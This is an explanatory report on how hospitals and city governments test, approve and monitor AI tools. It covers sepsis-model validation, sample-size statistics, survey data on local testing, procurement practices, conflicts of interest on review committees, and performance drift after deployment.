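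A larger study covered nine hospitals in one network and more than 800,000 patient visits. It found that the Epic sepsis model did worse at hospitals where sepsis was more common, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. *Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) gives the results for each hospital. The AUROC was 0.54, barely better than guessing, at a hospital where 12% of patients had sepsis, and 0.72 at one where 4% did.

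Patel and colleagues pooled 22 outside studies of Epic's prediction tools, published between 2018 and August 2025. For the five tools with more than one study, the table compares Epic's own AUROC with the outside results. Some of the lowest scores come from unusual patient groups, such as people with COVID-19.

| What the tool predicts | Epic's figure | Outside studies, pooled | Range across sites and groups |
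|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis (first version) | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 | 0.54–0.72 |
| Transfer to intensive care or death | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.63–0.85 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.51–0.76 |
| Need for end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.71–0.82 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.58–0.65 |

Epic's figures were about right for patient deterioration but far too high for missed appointments. A committee that had only those figures could not have known which to trust. Once the federal disclosure rule lapses, committees may have to ask for even the vendor's figures.

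An Epic spokesperson replied that most of these studies tested first-generation models and that hospitals can now tune the sepsis model to their own patients, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*. That is a fair point, since Epic reported AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86 for its second sepsis model, and Wong and colleagues measured similar values. Even the first model reached 0.84 at the best of their four sites, as good as Epic had advertised. But four years after the Michigan results, more than 100 organizations were still using the first model.

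The rural hospital could probably have caught the problem by itself. With 30 sepsis cases and a true AUROC of 0.63, the usual formula gives a confidence interval of about 0.52 to 0.74. That falls just short of 0.76, the bottom of Epic's range, so the hospital would have had good reason to question the vendor's figure. Results would vary by chance, but about two in three tests of that size would have ruled out 0.76. A small test is therefore worth running because it can often expose a false claim, although it can't confirm a true one precisely.

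### One set of scores, two results

The university hospital has enough cases but can still get a misleading answer from them. Tuttle and colleagues ran Epic's second sepsis model silently for eleven weeks in 2024, without tuning it to local patients, and analyzed the same scores in two ways.

They first counted each patient once, as most clinical studies do. For patients with sepsis, they used the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began, and for everyone else, the highest score of the whole stay. The AUROC was 0.86, with about six false alarms for every true one.

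Then they looked at the scores as staff would see them during a patient's stay. Each hour, they took the highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight. The AUROC fell to 0.62, and there were about 24 false alerts for every true one.

The one-score-per-patient method makes the model look better because it uses information that nobody has at the bedside. It picks out the hours just before sepsis starts and ignores false alarms earlier in the same patient's stay. Patients without sepsis also tend to go home sooner, which gives the alert less time to go off by mistake. The hour-by-hour method has weaknesses too, since its result depends on how far ahead the researchers look. With a four-hour window, Wong and colleagues got AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.86 at their four health systems, which had all tuned the model first. Tuning may explain part of the difference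 from the Boston hospitals' results.

The two studies also bear on whether a committee should mute repeated alerts. Wong and colleagues recommend it, having calculated that an eight-hour pause after each alert would greatly reduce their number. When Tuttle and colleagues added the same pause to their hour-by-hour analysis, the AUROC dropped to 0.53, close to chance. Their explanation is that patients who later develop sepsis often set off an early false alarm, and the pause then hides a later, useful alert. Both findings can be right, since muting can spare staff many interruptions and still remove useful warnings. If a hospital turns muting on only after testing, it has not tested the alert in the form its nurses will see.

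### Tools that write text

Testing a sepsis alert on more patients takes almost no extra work, because a computer can match its scores with patient records. Testing an AI scribe requires someone to listen to each consultation and compare it with the note. There is no single correct note to check against, so reviewers must first agree on what counts as an error. A missing allergy, an invented symptom and a wrong dose are different errors, and each has its own rate.

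If reviewers check 300 notes and find no invented symptoms, the true rate could still be as high as 1% at 95% confidence, by the rule of three. At a clinic that writes 50,000 notes a year, that would be 500 notes with invented symptoms. Checking 300 notes takes 50 hours at ten minutes each. To lower the limit to 0.1%, reviewers would have to read 3,000 notes and find no errors, which takes 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work. Reviewers also miss errors. If they notice only 80% of them, the true rate after 300 clean notes could be as high as 1.25%.

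A test result for a text tool may also hold only for the setup that produced it. Yorke's eight setups of GPT-4o disagreed on about a quarter of the parliamentary questions, although the model only had to choose among 21 topics. A scribe writes free text, so its output can vary in many more ways, and the vendor can change its instructions or the underlying model without the hospital noticing. Two runs on the same recording can also differ, so a thorough test would run each recording twice, which doubles the reading.

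Hospitals have adopted these tools quickly anyway. In a 2024 survey, 31.5% of hospitals had generative AI built into their record system and another 24.7% planned to add it within a year, according to *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025* (Becker's Hospital Review).

Rough checks are still possible, and some take little effort. A writer for Route Fifty (2026), a news site on state and local government, asked the public chatbots of Denver, Atlanta and Winter Haven, Florida, typical residents' questions, such as how to get housing assistance. The writer found different problems with each and concluded that cities were launching systems without understanding what they had bought. A fourth chatbot, in Palo Alto, was offline weeks after its launch because of a technical problem between two vendors. A few questions can't establish an error rate, but any of these cities could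 have asked them before launch.

### How many hospitals test

The best figures on testing in US hospitals come from a yearly survey by the American Hospital Association. ONC, which funds the survey's technology questions, analyzed the answers on predictive AI, meaning tools that use past data to classify patients or score their risk. The share of hospitals using these tools through their record system rose from 66% in 2023 to 71% in 2024. That year, 80% of the hospitals with predictive AI got at least some of it from the company that supplied their record system.

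Of the hospitals with predictive AI in 2024, 82% said they had tested at least a few of their models for accuracy and 74% for bias, and 79% said they had evaluated or monitored models after introducing them. Fewer had tested all or most of their models, with 71% doing so for accuracy and 57% for bias, up from 63% and 44% in 2023.

A 2025 study by Nong and colleagues in the journal *Health Affairs*, summarized by Healthcare Dive, gives figures of 61% for accuracy testing and 44% for bias testing. It used the 2023 survey, and its figures are close to ONC's 2023 figures for hospitals that tested all or most of their models. Comparing its 61% with ONC's 82% would therefore exaggerate the growth in testing. Measured the same way in both years, accuracy testing rose by eight percentage points.

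ONC also broke the 2024 answers down by type of hospital. The last two columns cover hospitals that use predictive AI and appear to count only those that tested all or most of their models.

| Type of hospital | Uses predictive AI | Tests for accuracy | Tests for bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 beds | 59% | 65% | 52% |
| 400 beds or more | 96% | 74% | 61% |
| Government-owned | 44% | 53% | 43% |
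| Nonprofit | 80% | 72% | 55% |
| For-profit | 69% | 83% | 83% |
| Independent | 37% | 41% | 31% |
| Part of a health system | 86% | 76% | 62% |
| Uses the leading record vendor | 90% | 80% | 64% |
| Uses another record vendor | 50% | 52% | 45% |

Size matters less for accuracy testing than membership in a health system. The gap in testing rates is nine percentage points between small and large hospitals, but 35 between independent hospitals and members of a system. The second gap was 22 points in 2023, and it widened because testing became more common in health systems but slightly less common at independent hospitals. A 60-bed hospital in a system may therefore be in a much better position to test an AI tool than an independent hospital of the same size.

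This is less certain because the survey asked whether staff had evaluated models "using data from your hospital or health system". A small hospital could truthfully answer yes even if its health system had tested the alert only at a distant university hospital. The nearly identical figures for accuracy and bias at for-profit hospitals suggest that a few chains may have given one answer for all their sites.

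Hospitals that built their own tools were more likely to test them than hospitals that got a model from the vendor of their health record system, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*, another account of Nong and colleagues' study. This makes sense, since a hospital that can build a model has people who can test one. But bought models need local testing more, because they have usually learned from other hospitals' patients and are more likely to fail locally.

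The hospitals reported all these answers themselves. ONC asked for the person who knew most about the hospital's health IT, typically the chief information officer, but in 2024, 15% didn't know whether the hospital had tested its models for accuracy, and 21% didn't know whether it had tested them for bias. Only 51% of hospitals responded that year, down from 58%. ONC adjusted for known differences such as size and ownership, but it could not adjust for the possibility that hospitals with better practices were more willing to reply.

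The survey also did not ask how good the tests were. A hospital that compared 30 sepsis cases with the vendor's scores would give the same answer as one that ran a silent trial on 200,000 visits. Outsiders also see few of these tests. Patel and colleagues found only 22 studies of Epic's tools published in more than seven years, although 95 organizations were using just one of those tools, the second sepsis model.

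No results newer than 2024 appear to be public. The American Hospital Association (2026) again asks about hospitals' adoption and use of AI in its 2026 questionnaire, so newer results should follow.

### City governments

A hospital can run a sepsis alert silently on records it already holds, but cities often can't test a product at all before they buy it. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 19 employees of seven US cities, the same interviews behind Eslami and colleagues' guide for local governments. The cities generally had to negotiate and sign a contract before they could access a vendor's system, and several employees regretted the terms once problems appeared.

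Many purchases never reached that stage. City rules usually let employees buy items below a price limit at their own discretion, often with a city payment card, so free and low-cost AI tools could come in without a bid, a negotiated contract or any notice to the IT department. An IT director in one city said the department had little control over these purchases and often could not see them. Employees could also join a contract that another government had already signed, usually without adding terms of their own. Johnson and colleagues conclude that most AI arrives by these routes. The limits are meant to focus attention on risky purchases, but price is a poor guide to an AI tool's risk. In one city, an employee used a free transcription tool that could have exposed residents' information to the vendor.

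When employees did ask questions, vendors often refused to answer. Some declined to fill in a standard questionnaire, citing intellectual property. Others would not give accuracy figures for different groups of residents, or say whether they would train their models on the city's data. One IT director rejected a product because the vendor called basic performance information "proprietary", an answer the city's policy did not accept. In other cities, the staff who reviewed AI could not stop a purchase, and many purchases went ahead even though the vendor had not met the city's standards.

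Even a complete answer from a vendor did not always help. One privacy manager described asking vendors for an R-squared value, which measures how much of the variation in an outcome a model accounts for, and having no way to tell whether the number was good. Vendors measured performance on their own private data, so cities could not compare products. When buying one chatbot, the team never discussed with the vendor that the chatbot might give false information.

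Some cities tested AI tools themselves after buying them. The vendor of a gunshot detection system didn't give one city any performance results or advice on how to measure performance, so the staff developed their own measures. One chief information officer welcomed such testing as a check on vendors' selective reporting and a way to build the city's expertise. Seven of the 19 interviewees thought monitoring was the vendor's job, although a vendor has little reason to report bad results.

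Johnson and colleagues found their interviewees through professional contacts, and the sample leans toward large cities, which probably have more expertise than smaller ones. The interviews took place between December 2023 and June 2024, when many cities were just starting to write AI rules.

More recent evidence suggests that better questionnaires are only a partial solution. The GovAI Coalition's AI FactSheet, which more than 300 public organizations use, asks vendors 23 open questions about a product, including how they tested it. *Disclosure or Marketing* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) draws on 39 completed FactSheets and interviews with nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies. Agencies wanted to use the FactSheets to check products, but vendors often treated them as marketing or as a low-risk formality. The answers often lacked the detail on design and testing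 that a buyer would need, and the coalition mainly checked whether a FactSheet was complete. Kuehnert and colleagues still think FactSheets are useful for starting a conversation with a vendor, if some form of testing follows.

The Open Contracting Partnership, a nonprofit that advises governments on purchasing, found a similar lack of expertise when it spoke with more than 50 practitioners and experts in the United States, Europe and elsewhere. According to its *Governments risk "expensive failures" without smarter AI procurement, new report warns*, many agencies buy ready-made AI tools without the expertise to check vendors' claims or judge whether the price is fair. Approval can be slow even for low-risk projects, so a long process doesn't show that anyone has tested the product.

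Open Contracting Partnership's *The surprising shifts in how the public sector is buying AI* reports that governments increasingly buy centrally. One IT office negotiates a license for all departments, and each department then decides how to use the tool. The central office may check security and price, but it can't test uses nobody has thought of yet. A department may assume the central office has already checked the tool for its purpose.

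### Pilots in San Antonio

San Antonio shows that a city can do better. For seven years Emily Royall led a city team that ran fixed-term trials of new technology with vendors and then advised the city's leaders on the results. Royall's 2025 article, *Cities Need a New Model for Incentivizing Responsible AI*, reports nearly 30 pilots, including AI cameras, chatbots for residents and generative AI for purchasing. Classification software trained on closed campuses in midwestern cities often failed on San Antonio's streets.

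San Antonio's police department also found that AI wasn't very good at watching security cameras for events that needed a person's attention, according to Axios' *How the city of San Antonio is using AI* (2025). Craig Hopkins, the city's chief information officer, said the city could go on experimenting for another five years before making any big AI purchases. Long Beach, California, also stopped after a trial, pausing a chatbot when residents gave it middling ratings and it proved no better than an ordinary search bar, Government Technology reports.

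A pilot like this can find a serious fault with few cases. If a vendor says its camera software spots 90% of incidents and it spots 8 of the first 20, the chance of a result that bad is less than one in ten million if the claim is true. Supporting the claim takes far more evidence. The city would need about 100 incidents to have a good chance of showing that software which really spots 90% does better than 80%. Pilots are therefore best at screening out tools that plainly don't work, which seems to be how San Antonio used them.

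Royall does not say how many of the pilots failed, or publish the results, so another city can't check the findings or reuse them. San Antonio also had staff whose job was to run these trials, which most small towns lack. Royall's team used lessons from the pilots to write AI requirements into larger purchases, but found that San Antonio was too small a customer to make vendors accept them.

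## Who influences the people who approve?

A committee with enough cases and a sound test can still approve a bad tool if its members favor the seller or their own institution. Suppose the university hospital's committee is about to vote on the sepsis alert. The vendor may have paid the chief medical officer to speak at conferences and supplied most of the figures in the file. The hospital may own shares in the vendor. The doctors on the committee may like the alert because it leaves treatment to them, or dislike it because managers could use it to check how fast they respond.

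Researchers have measured payments and personal ties on drug committees and ethics boards, but their results may not apply to AI committees, because AI vendors don't sell the way drug companies do. There is more direct evidence that hospitals and cities depend on AI sellers for information.

### Doctors who ask for a drug

Influence on a drug committee can begin with the doctor who requests the drug. Chren and Landefeld (1994), in *Physicians Behavior and Their Interactions with Drug Companies*, studied a university hospital where 40 physicians had asked for additions to the formulary between January 1989 and October 1990. They asked these physicians and a comparison group of 80 others, chosen at random, about their dealings with drug companies, and 105 of the 120 replied.

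The physicians who had made requests were more likely than the comparison physicians to have accepted company money to attend or speak at symposia or to do research (odds ratio 5.1, 95% confidence interval 2.0 to 13.2). An odds ratio of 1 would mean no difference between the groups. If 30% of the comparison physicians had taken such money, for example, an odds ratio of 5.1 would mean that about 69% of the requesters had.

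Physicians were also more likely than their colleagues to have requested a particular company's drug if they had met that company's sales representatives (odds ratio 13.2) or accepted its money (19.2). The second figure is very imprecise, with an interval of 2.3 to 156.9.

Those figures could partly reflect that some doctors both like new drugs and enjoy talking to salespeople. Chren and Landefeld therefore also compared companies the same physicians had dealt with and companies they had not. Physicians were more likely to request a company's drugs if they had met its representatives, with an odds ratio of 4.9. The odds ratio was only 1.7 for companies whose money they had accepted, with a confidence interval starting at 1.0.

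The study can't show whether doctors' contact with a company or their preference for its drugs came first. A cardiologist who already wants a drug may call the company, and companies have reason to pay specialists who already favor their products. The study also covers only one hospital, more than 30 years ago, and it measured requests but not the drug committee's decisions on them. Still, a committee spends much of its time on requests, so a company that influences them also influences the committee's agenda.

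Some AI committees get their information from a staff member who champions the tool. A vendor that pays that person as an adviser might gain the same kind of influence, although the drug study can't show how much.

### Ties among the reviewers

Ethics board members often have ties to companies too. *Industry Relationships Among Academic Institutional Review Board Members* (Vogeli, Applebaum and colleagues, 2015) reports a 2014 survey of members at the 115 most research-intensive US medical schools and teaching hospitals, and compares their answers with those from a 2005 survey that asked the same questions.

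| Ethics board members' answers | 2005 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Had a relationship with industry | 37.2% | 32.1% |
| Felt that another member had not properly disclosed a financial relationship | 10.8% | 6.7% |
| Felt pressure from their institution or department to approve a study | 18.6% | 10.0% |
| Always disclosed their relationships (members with a conflict) | 54.9% | 80.0% |

The drop in the first row could be due to chance, but the other changes are probably real. Members had become more open about their ties, but those with a conflict were about as likely as before to vote on the study concerned. According to GAO, the 2014 survey found that 25% of them had done so and 32% had not always left the room, although federal rules bar them from taking part in such reviews.

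The Los Angeles Times' *Financial ties found among clinical trials* reports that more than 85% of board members in the 2005 survey said their colleagues' relationships with industry did not influence decisions. That is weak reassurance, since people are poor judges of bias in colleagues they like. Vogeli and colleagues also found signs of the opposite bias, with some members presenting industry studies to the board less favorably than they should have.

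Hospitals would find it hard to keep everyone with a tie to a company off a committee. If 32% of possible members have such a tie, a ten-person committee chosen at random has about a 98% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.68¹⁰). Most of those ties would be with companies that have no product under review, so a rule that covers only the product under review would exclude far fewer people.

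### When the seller holds the information

An AI vendor can influence a committee without paying anyone, because it often knows things about the tool that the buyer cannot find out. Many California hospitals and city employees have reported being unable to get such information.

A vendor can mislead a committee without stating a false number. An alert that catches 70% of sepsis cases overall will catch 80% or more in about one in six tests of 30 cases. A vendor that runs such a test at five hospitals has a nearly 60% chance of getting at least one result that good, and could show the committee only that one. A committee can protect itself by asking for the results from every site where the vendor has tested the tool, including sites that decided not to buy it.

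The company that supplies a hospital's record system has more leverage over the hospital than other vendors do. Most US hospitals with predictive AI get at least some of it from that company. The company may control the data feed, the screen where alerts appear and the settings for testing the model, and a hospital can't easily threaten to leave. In the 2024 hospital survey, users of the leading record vendor were more likely than other hospitals to test their models for accuracy. This is some evidence against the idea that dependence on the vendor leads hospitals to check less, but it doesn't show that dependence is harmless, because those hospitals may simply have been larger or richer.

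Free trials may also influence approval. It is a plausible inference that a free pilot makes a later contract more likely. After six months, for example, nurses may have built an alert into their rounds, so the committee would be deciding whether to remove a tool they already use. If the committee rejected the tool, the person who arranged the pilot would also have to admit that it failed. San Antonio limited this risk by fixing the length of its trials in advance. Pilots don't always end in a purchase, and Long Beach paused its chatbot after one.

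### The institution's own money

In 1999 an 18-year-old volunteer, Jesse Gelsinger, died in a gene therapy experiment at the University of Pennsylvania. The lead researcher held shares in a company that could gain millions of dollars depending on the results, according to *Members of the Same Club*. Universities have since generally required researchers to disclose such interests.

An institution can have a financial stake in a study, just as a researcher can. GAO's 2023 review of ethics boards lists universities and hospitals that earn money from research, invest in the companies that sponsor it, or accept their gifts. Federal rules cover how boards handle a member's conflict of interest but don't require them to address the institution's. Ten of the 11 boards that GAO interviewed had procedures for institutional conflicts anyway. Four of the five boards that belonged to institutions didn't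 let people who raise research money serve as members, and some institutions could send a study to an outside board when they had a stake in it.

A hospital that has built its own sepsis alert and hopes to license it to others has a similar conflict, because its committee members work for the organization that would lose money if they refused the alert. Hospitals that build their own predictive tools are also more likely to test them, so ownership may bring better evidence as well as a motive to interpret it favorably. A hospital can also have a stake in a product it doesn't own. If executives have already counted on savings from an AI scribe in next year's budget, refusing it would create a shortfall.

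### Ethics boards that sponsors pay

Commercial ethics boards charge a study's sponsor for reviewing it, and their share of reviews has grown. GAO found that boards with no tie to a research institution reviewed 25% of investigational drug research in 2012 and 48% in 2021. Two companies backed by private equity, WCG and Advarra, did about 92% of those reviews in 2021, and so reviewed about 44% of all the drug research in that year's data.

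In *Should Society Allow Research Ethics Boards to Be Run As For-Profit Enterprises?* (2006), Emanuel thinks commercial boards can review studies as well as academic ones, while Lemmens and Elliott object that these boards earn their income from clients who want approval. In a 2020 letter, Senator Warren's office called this an inherent conflict of interest, which may lead boards to approve as many studies as possible, as fast as possible.

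Defenders reply that people can be paid without losing their judgment, and that university boards have conflicts too. In 2014, one in ten academic members still felt pressure to approve studies. According to Penn Medicine, the bioethicist Holly Fernandez Lynch thinks neither model is perfect, but is especially concerned about private equity because the owners' goals may differ from those of research participants.

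Commercial boards approve studies faster. Two of them told GAO that they took about three weeks from submission to final approval, while two boards at institutions took about 18 weeks. Commercial boards may be faster because they look less closely, but they also meet more often and pay their members, and university boards sometimes spend time improving a study's design as well as judging its risks. Some people GAO interviewed praised the training and resources that private investment had brought.

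*How private equity oversees the ethics of drug research*, a 2025 New York Times investigation republished by Swissinfo, describes the closest financial tie. In late 2019 the parent company of Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of Ozempic, bought a stake in WCG. Novo had used WCG for 17 trials since 2012, about two a year, and used it for at least 46 over the next six years, about eight a year. Novo was testing new uses for Ozempic's main ingredient during that time, which probably accounts for some of the increase.

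The reviews are confidential, so the investigation could not show that WCG was lenient with its part-owner. WCG has told US securities regulators that its commercial interests are separate from its ethics reviews. Three former Advarra employees also described quotas for processing consent forms. Advarra denied this and said it recommends changes to the vast majority of the studies it reviews.

Sponsors can also take a study that one board refuses to another board, according to Slate. If each board has an 80% chance of refusing an unsound study, whatever the others decide, a sponsor willing to try three boards will get an approval about 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³). GAO's undercover investigators did roughly this in 2009, when they sent one fake device to three commercial boards and got one approval. The other two boards refused, even though that meant turning away a paying client.

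An AI vendor can try another hospital after a refusal too, but it gains less by doing so, because a hospital's approval of a sepsis alert covers only that hospital, while one ethics board's approval can cover every hospital in a trial. Hospitals also pay for their own AI reviews, so the vendor isn't the committee's customer. This advantage of local approval would disappear if hospitals began to rely on outside reviewers whom vendors paid.

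### The dispute over the Coalition for Health AI

The Coalition for Health AI, which wrote the responsible use guidance with the Joint Commission, has been accused of capture more than any other body in this field. Its founding members included Microsoft and Amazon as well as large health systems. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs* reports that health systems including Duke, Mayo Clinic, Stanford and Johns Hopkins pledged $1.25 million to it. Until July 2024, two senior federal health officials were non-voting members of its board. One of them headed ONC, the agency that issued the source attributes rule.

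In October 2025 the deputy health secretary, Jim O'Neill, and the FDA commissioner, Marty Makary, attacked the coalition in *Harnessing AI to make America healthy again*, published in the Washington Examiner. They argued that established technology companies and large hospital systems had built it, perhaps to undercut new competitors, and that the Biden administration had given it the power to regulate startups. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., accused it of trying to build a "regulatory cartel", according to OR Manager (2025).

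The economic argument behind the charge is sound but limited. If a standard requires a test that costs $100,000 per product, a company with 100 hospital customers spends $1,000 per customer, while a startup with five spends $20,000. Large companies can afford strict standards more easily, and they may favor tests that are stricter than patients need or that suit their own products. Gizmodo reported that the coalition had roughly 15 working groups on particular uses of AI, led by researchers from companies such as Amazon, Intel, Oracle and Microsoft.

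Brian Anderson, chief executive of the Coalition for Health AI, answers that it brings people together to work out best practices and regulates nobody. He also says its 3,000 members include startups and smaller providers, according to KFF Health News' *HHS Declares Coalition For Health AI Won't Squeeze Out The Startups* (2025). The number of members is weak evidence about influence, since a few companies could still write the drafts. His point about regulation is stronger, because hospitals remain free to ignore the coalition's guidance. The Biden administration promoted the coalition's idea of a national network of laboratories to test health AI, but the network never opened.

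The critics have interests too. Fierce Healthcare lists a16z, a venture capital fund that invests in health care, among the coalition's early detractors, and startups in such a fund's portfolio would have to pay for the tests. The article also discloses that its reporter accepted a job at a health AI company while working on it, and says the company was not a source.

Microsoft and Amazon left the coalition after the officials' article appeared, but Anderson said no health care providers had. The coalition now presents itself mainly as a voice for providers, so the complaint about big technology companies applies less than it did in 2024. Its financial ties to startups have received less attention. Some startups share revenue with the coalition instead of paying a membership fee, according to one of them, and the coalition has recommended vetted companies to its members as partners for AI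 governance. It has not disclosed the terms. If its income depends on how much those partners sell, it has a reason to vet them leniently. In February 2026 it told partner companies to stop describing themselves as certified by the coalition.

A rural hospital that ignores the coalition because it distrusts it would most likely rely on the vendor's slides, which are not independent either. The coalition's advice is therefore best compared with what a small hospital would otherwise use, but neither the officials nor Anderson offered evidence on which is more biased. According to Hughes (2026), in *CHAI's CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap*, Anderson now sees proving that tools work, more than policy, as the industry's biggest obstacle.

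### Professional control as capture

Even if companies are kept out of approval decisions, the professionals who make them have interests of their own. A 2026 commentary in JAMA Surgery argued that surgeons must lead the governance of AI in the operating room, since otherwise engineers, administrators and regulators will write the rules. Singer (2026), in *Who Should Govern Surgical AI?*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, replied that this would be "a different form of capture", because surgeons might set standards that protect established practitioners, delay new methods or limit patients' choices while sincerely believing they were protecting patients.

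Singer supports this with two examples from US health policy. Some states limit what nurse practitioners may do without a doctor, often with little evidence that the limits help patients. Some also require a new hospital to prove that the area needs it, and existing hospitals have used this rule to block competitors. Singer would rather rely on clear liability, honest disclosure of how well tools perform, and patients' freedom to accept or decline them. Independent organizations could still evaluate tools, but their verdicts would be advisory.

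The examples show that professions can use safety rules against competitors, but those rules are state laws. A hospital's AI committee decides for only one hospital, and a surgeon who dislikes its decision can work elsewhere. Singer's remedy also suits some tools better than others. Someone planning a gallbladder operation can ask whether a robot will do part of it. A patient who arrives confused and feverish at the rural hospital can't choose a sepsis alert and will probably never know that one is running.

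The warning still applies to AI committees, because clinicians usually hold many of the seats. If they behave as professions have elsewhere, they might be quick to approve a scribe that saves them an hour of typing, and slow to approve a tool that flags their own late diagnoses or lets nurses do work that doctors now do. It would help to have a member from outside the hospital, who gains nothing from either decision. Ethics boards must have such a member, though GAO notes that federal rules let a board vote without that member present. Some boards require the outside member to attend.

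### Which safeguards anyone has tested

The best-tested safeguard is limiting contact between sellers and doctors. One study examined prescriptions for 262 drugs at 19 US academic medical centers before and after they restricted visits and gifts from drug representatives, and compared them with prescriptions by doctors at centers without such rules. Doctors under the new rules prescribed the marketed drugs 8.7% less often and drugs without such marketing about 6% more often, according to WESA's *Restricting Gifts From Pharma Reps May Change Doctors' Prescribing Habits*. Fierce Healthcare's *Study finds when hospitals limit pharma sales representatives, doctors prescribe more generics* reports that the effects were modest and appeared at only some of the hospitals. The study measured prescribing, not committee votes, but it suggests more strongly than Chren and Landefeld's survey that contact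 with a seller changes what doctors choose, because the doctors' behavior changed after the rules did.

Disclosure is much more common, but the evidence for it is weaker. The ethics board surveys suggest that members can learn to disclose their ties and still vote when they shouldn't. Many policies are also weak. *Conflicts of Interest and Medicaid Drug Selection Committees* (Socha, 2013) describes a study of policies from 27 state Medicaid programs, covering the committees that choose their drugs. Eighteen required members to disclose conflicts at a stated frequency, 14 required members with a conflict to step aside, and only four banned any relationships outright. Eight called for immediate dismissal of members who failed to disclose, but most mentioned no enforcement. Connecticut let a member who had stepped aside stay in the room.

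Public drug committees in South-East Asia consistently ask members to declare their interests but less often specify when or how frequently, according to *Disclosure, transparency, and accountability*. The Harvard Gazette (2009) reported that many ethics boards at US medical schools did not require members to disclose industry ties.

Hospitals have stronger options. A drug committee can exclude anyone with a relevant tie, or split the work between two committees, for example by having specialists with company ties advise and a group without such ties decide. Several hospitals can also pool their reviews and share one formulary, which leaves fewer committees for companies to influence and makes it easier to find members without ties. These options cost more or reduce local control. A three-person committee in a rural hospital can't split in two, and if it excluded its pharmacist, the remaining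 members might not understand the product.

Several of the commercial ethics boards that GAO interviewed keep salespeople away from their reviewers or forbid members to own shares in the company. Some experts told GAO that there was no evidence that such practices, or procedures for handling members' conflicts of interest, led to more ethical decisions or better protection. The main proposals for ethics boards are still only recommendations. *Institutional Review Board (IRB) Accountability and Oversight*, a policy brief from the philanthropy Arnold Ventures, recommends that the government set performance standards for boards and that Congress consider accreditation.

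Some safeguards also conflict with each other. Keeping the names of drug committee members secret may well reduce lobbying, but it stops outsiders from finding out who has been paid. *The Pharmacy and Therapeutics Committee Revisited* (2016), an opinion article by a former chair of drug committees at three organizations, defends this secrecy. When the names of one health plan's committee members were public in the early 1990s, interest groups regularly contacted them to promote their products. The article suggests publishing members' credentials but not their names.

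One of the boards GAO interviewed checks its physician members for industry payments itself, using Open Payments, the federal database of payments from drug and device companies to doctors. An AI committee could do the same at almost no cost. But a company that sells only software outside device regulation would probably not appear there, so for a sepsis alert from such a company, the hospital would have to ask committee members and rely on their answers.

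## What happens after approval, and which tools are never reviewed?

An AI committee approves a tool as it is at the time, for the hospital's current patients and routines. The tool, the patients and the routines all change later, but the approval stays on file until somebody reopens it. Staff also use tools that the committee never reviewed.

### Drift in a risk score for veterans

The VA uses a score called Care Assessment Needs to estimate each primary care patient's risk of hospitalization or death within 90 days. Its developers trained the model on records from 2016, and the VA began using it in January 2019. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) used the unchanged model to calculate scores for more than five million veterans a year, then checked what had happened to the patients.

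In the first year, 18.3% of patients whose scores were in the top tenth went into hospital or died within 90 days. Four years later 14.3% did, and the score produced about 18,000 more false alarms. The percentage hardly changed in the first three years and fell in the last two, around the start of the COVID-19 pandemic.

Most of the fall happened because the score always flags 10% of patients, while the share of all veterans in the study who were hospitalized or died fell from 3.8% to 3.0%. In both the first and the last year, the score caught about 48% of the patients who had a bad outcome. At the 3.0% rate, it correctly flags about 1.4% of all patients (48% of 3.0%), or roughly one in seven of those it flags. Kolla and colleagues also retrained the model without the inputs that had changed most, such as telehealth use, and the fall did not shrink.

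The model was therefore finding at-risk patients about as well as before, but it had become less useful. A nurse would have had to call seven flagged patients to find one who was about to get worse, up from five or six. A committee that had approved the score on its 2016 figures would have underestimated this workload, even though the software had not changed.

Changes in how staff record data can affect a model's accuracy. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four AI tools at one large health care organization for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody changed the models or their thresholds. The AUROC of one tool, a sepsis alert, was 0.80 before launch, 0.79 in the first six months and 0.75 after that.

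The sepsis alert's calibration got worse sooner. Kopanitsa measured calibration with a slope that is 1 when predicted and actual risks match well, and lower when predictions are too extreme. The alert's slope fell from 0.99 to 0.86 in the first six months, and then to 0.69. For all four tools, the decline was correlated with missing or late inputs, such as laboratory results that had not arrived when the model ran, and had little to do with changes in patients' demographics. These findings come from one organization, and Kopanitsa does not name the products, so other hospitals can't tell whether they use them.

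### Updates from the vendor

University Hospitals Cleveland Medical Center uses a program that estimates the calcium in heart arteries, a sign of heart disease, from scans taken to look for lung cancer. The vendor replaced version 1.3 with version 1.4 under an FDA arrangement that lets companies make planned updates without a new review. Researchers at the hospital then ran both versions on scans from the same 110 patients, as Carey reports in *Opportunistic screening leads to AI performance discovery*.

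Version 1.4 found eight of ten stents (small tubes that hold an artery open) and version 1.3 had found none, so the improvement the vendor advertised was real. But in patients without stents, the average calcium score fell from 452.7 to 288.5, and 19 patients dropped into the "minimal" group. Radiologists preferred the older version's results in most cases, but Carey mentions no independent measurement of the calcium, which leaves some doubt about which version is right. The hospital couldn't automatically go back to version 1.3 and was still discussing with the vendor what to do.

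Updates to other equipment can have the same effect. The Royal College of Radiologists, the professional body for British radiologists, gives an example in its guidance *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026). A breast screening site updated the software of its mammography system. The AI stayed the same, but the share of scans it flagged tripled to nearly half, and staff had to set a new threshold. The guidance also describes a program that measures lung nodules. Its old and new versions disagreed on the number of nodules in 80% of cases, and for about 20% of patients their size measurements differed enough to change the follow-up.

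An update can also add AI to software that the hospital bought years earlier. A committee that learns about tools from purchase requests won't hear of it, because nobody makes a purchase. *AI Safety in Health Systems*, a Duke University white paper (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026), advises hospitals to ask vendors to disclose updates, particularly those that add AI functions, and to require vendors to point out changes that may affect safety.

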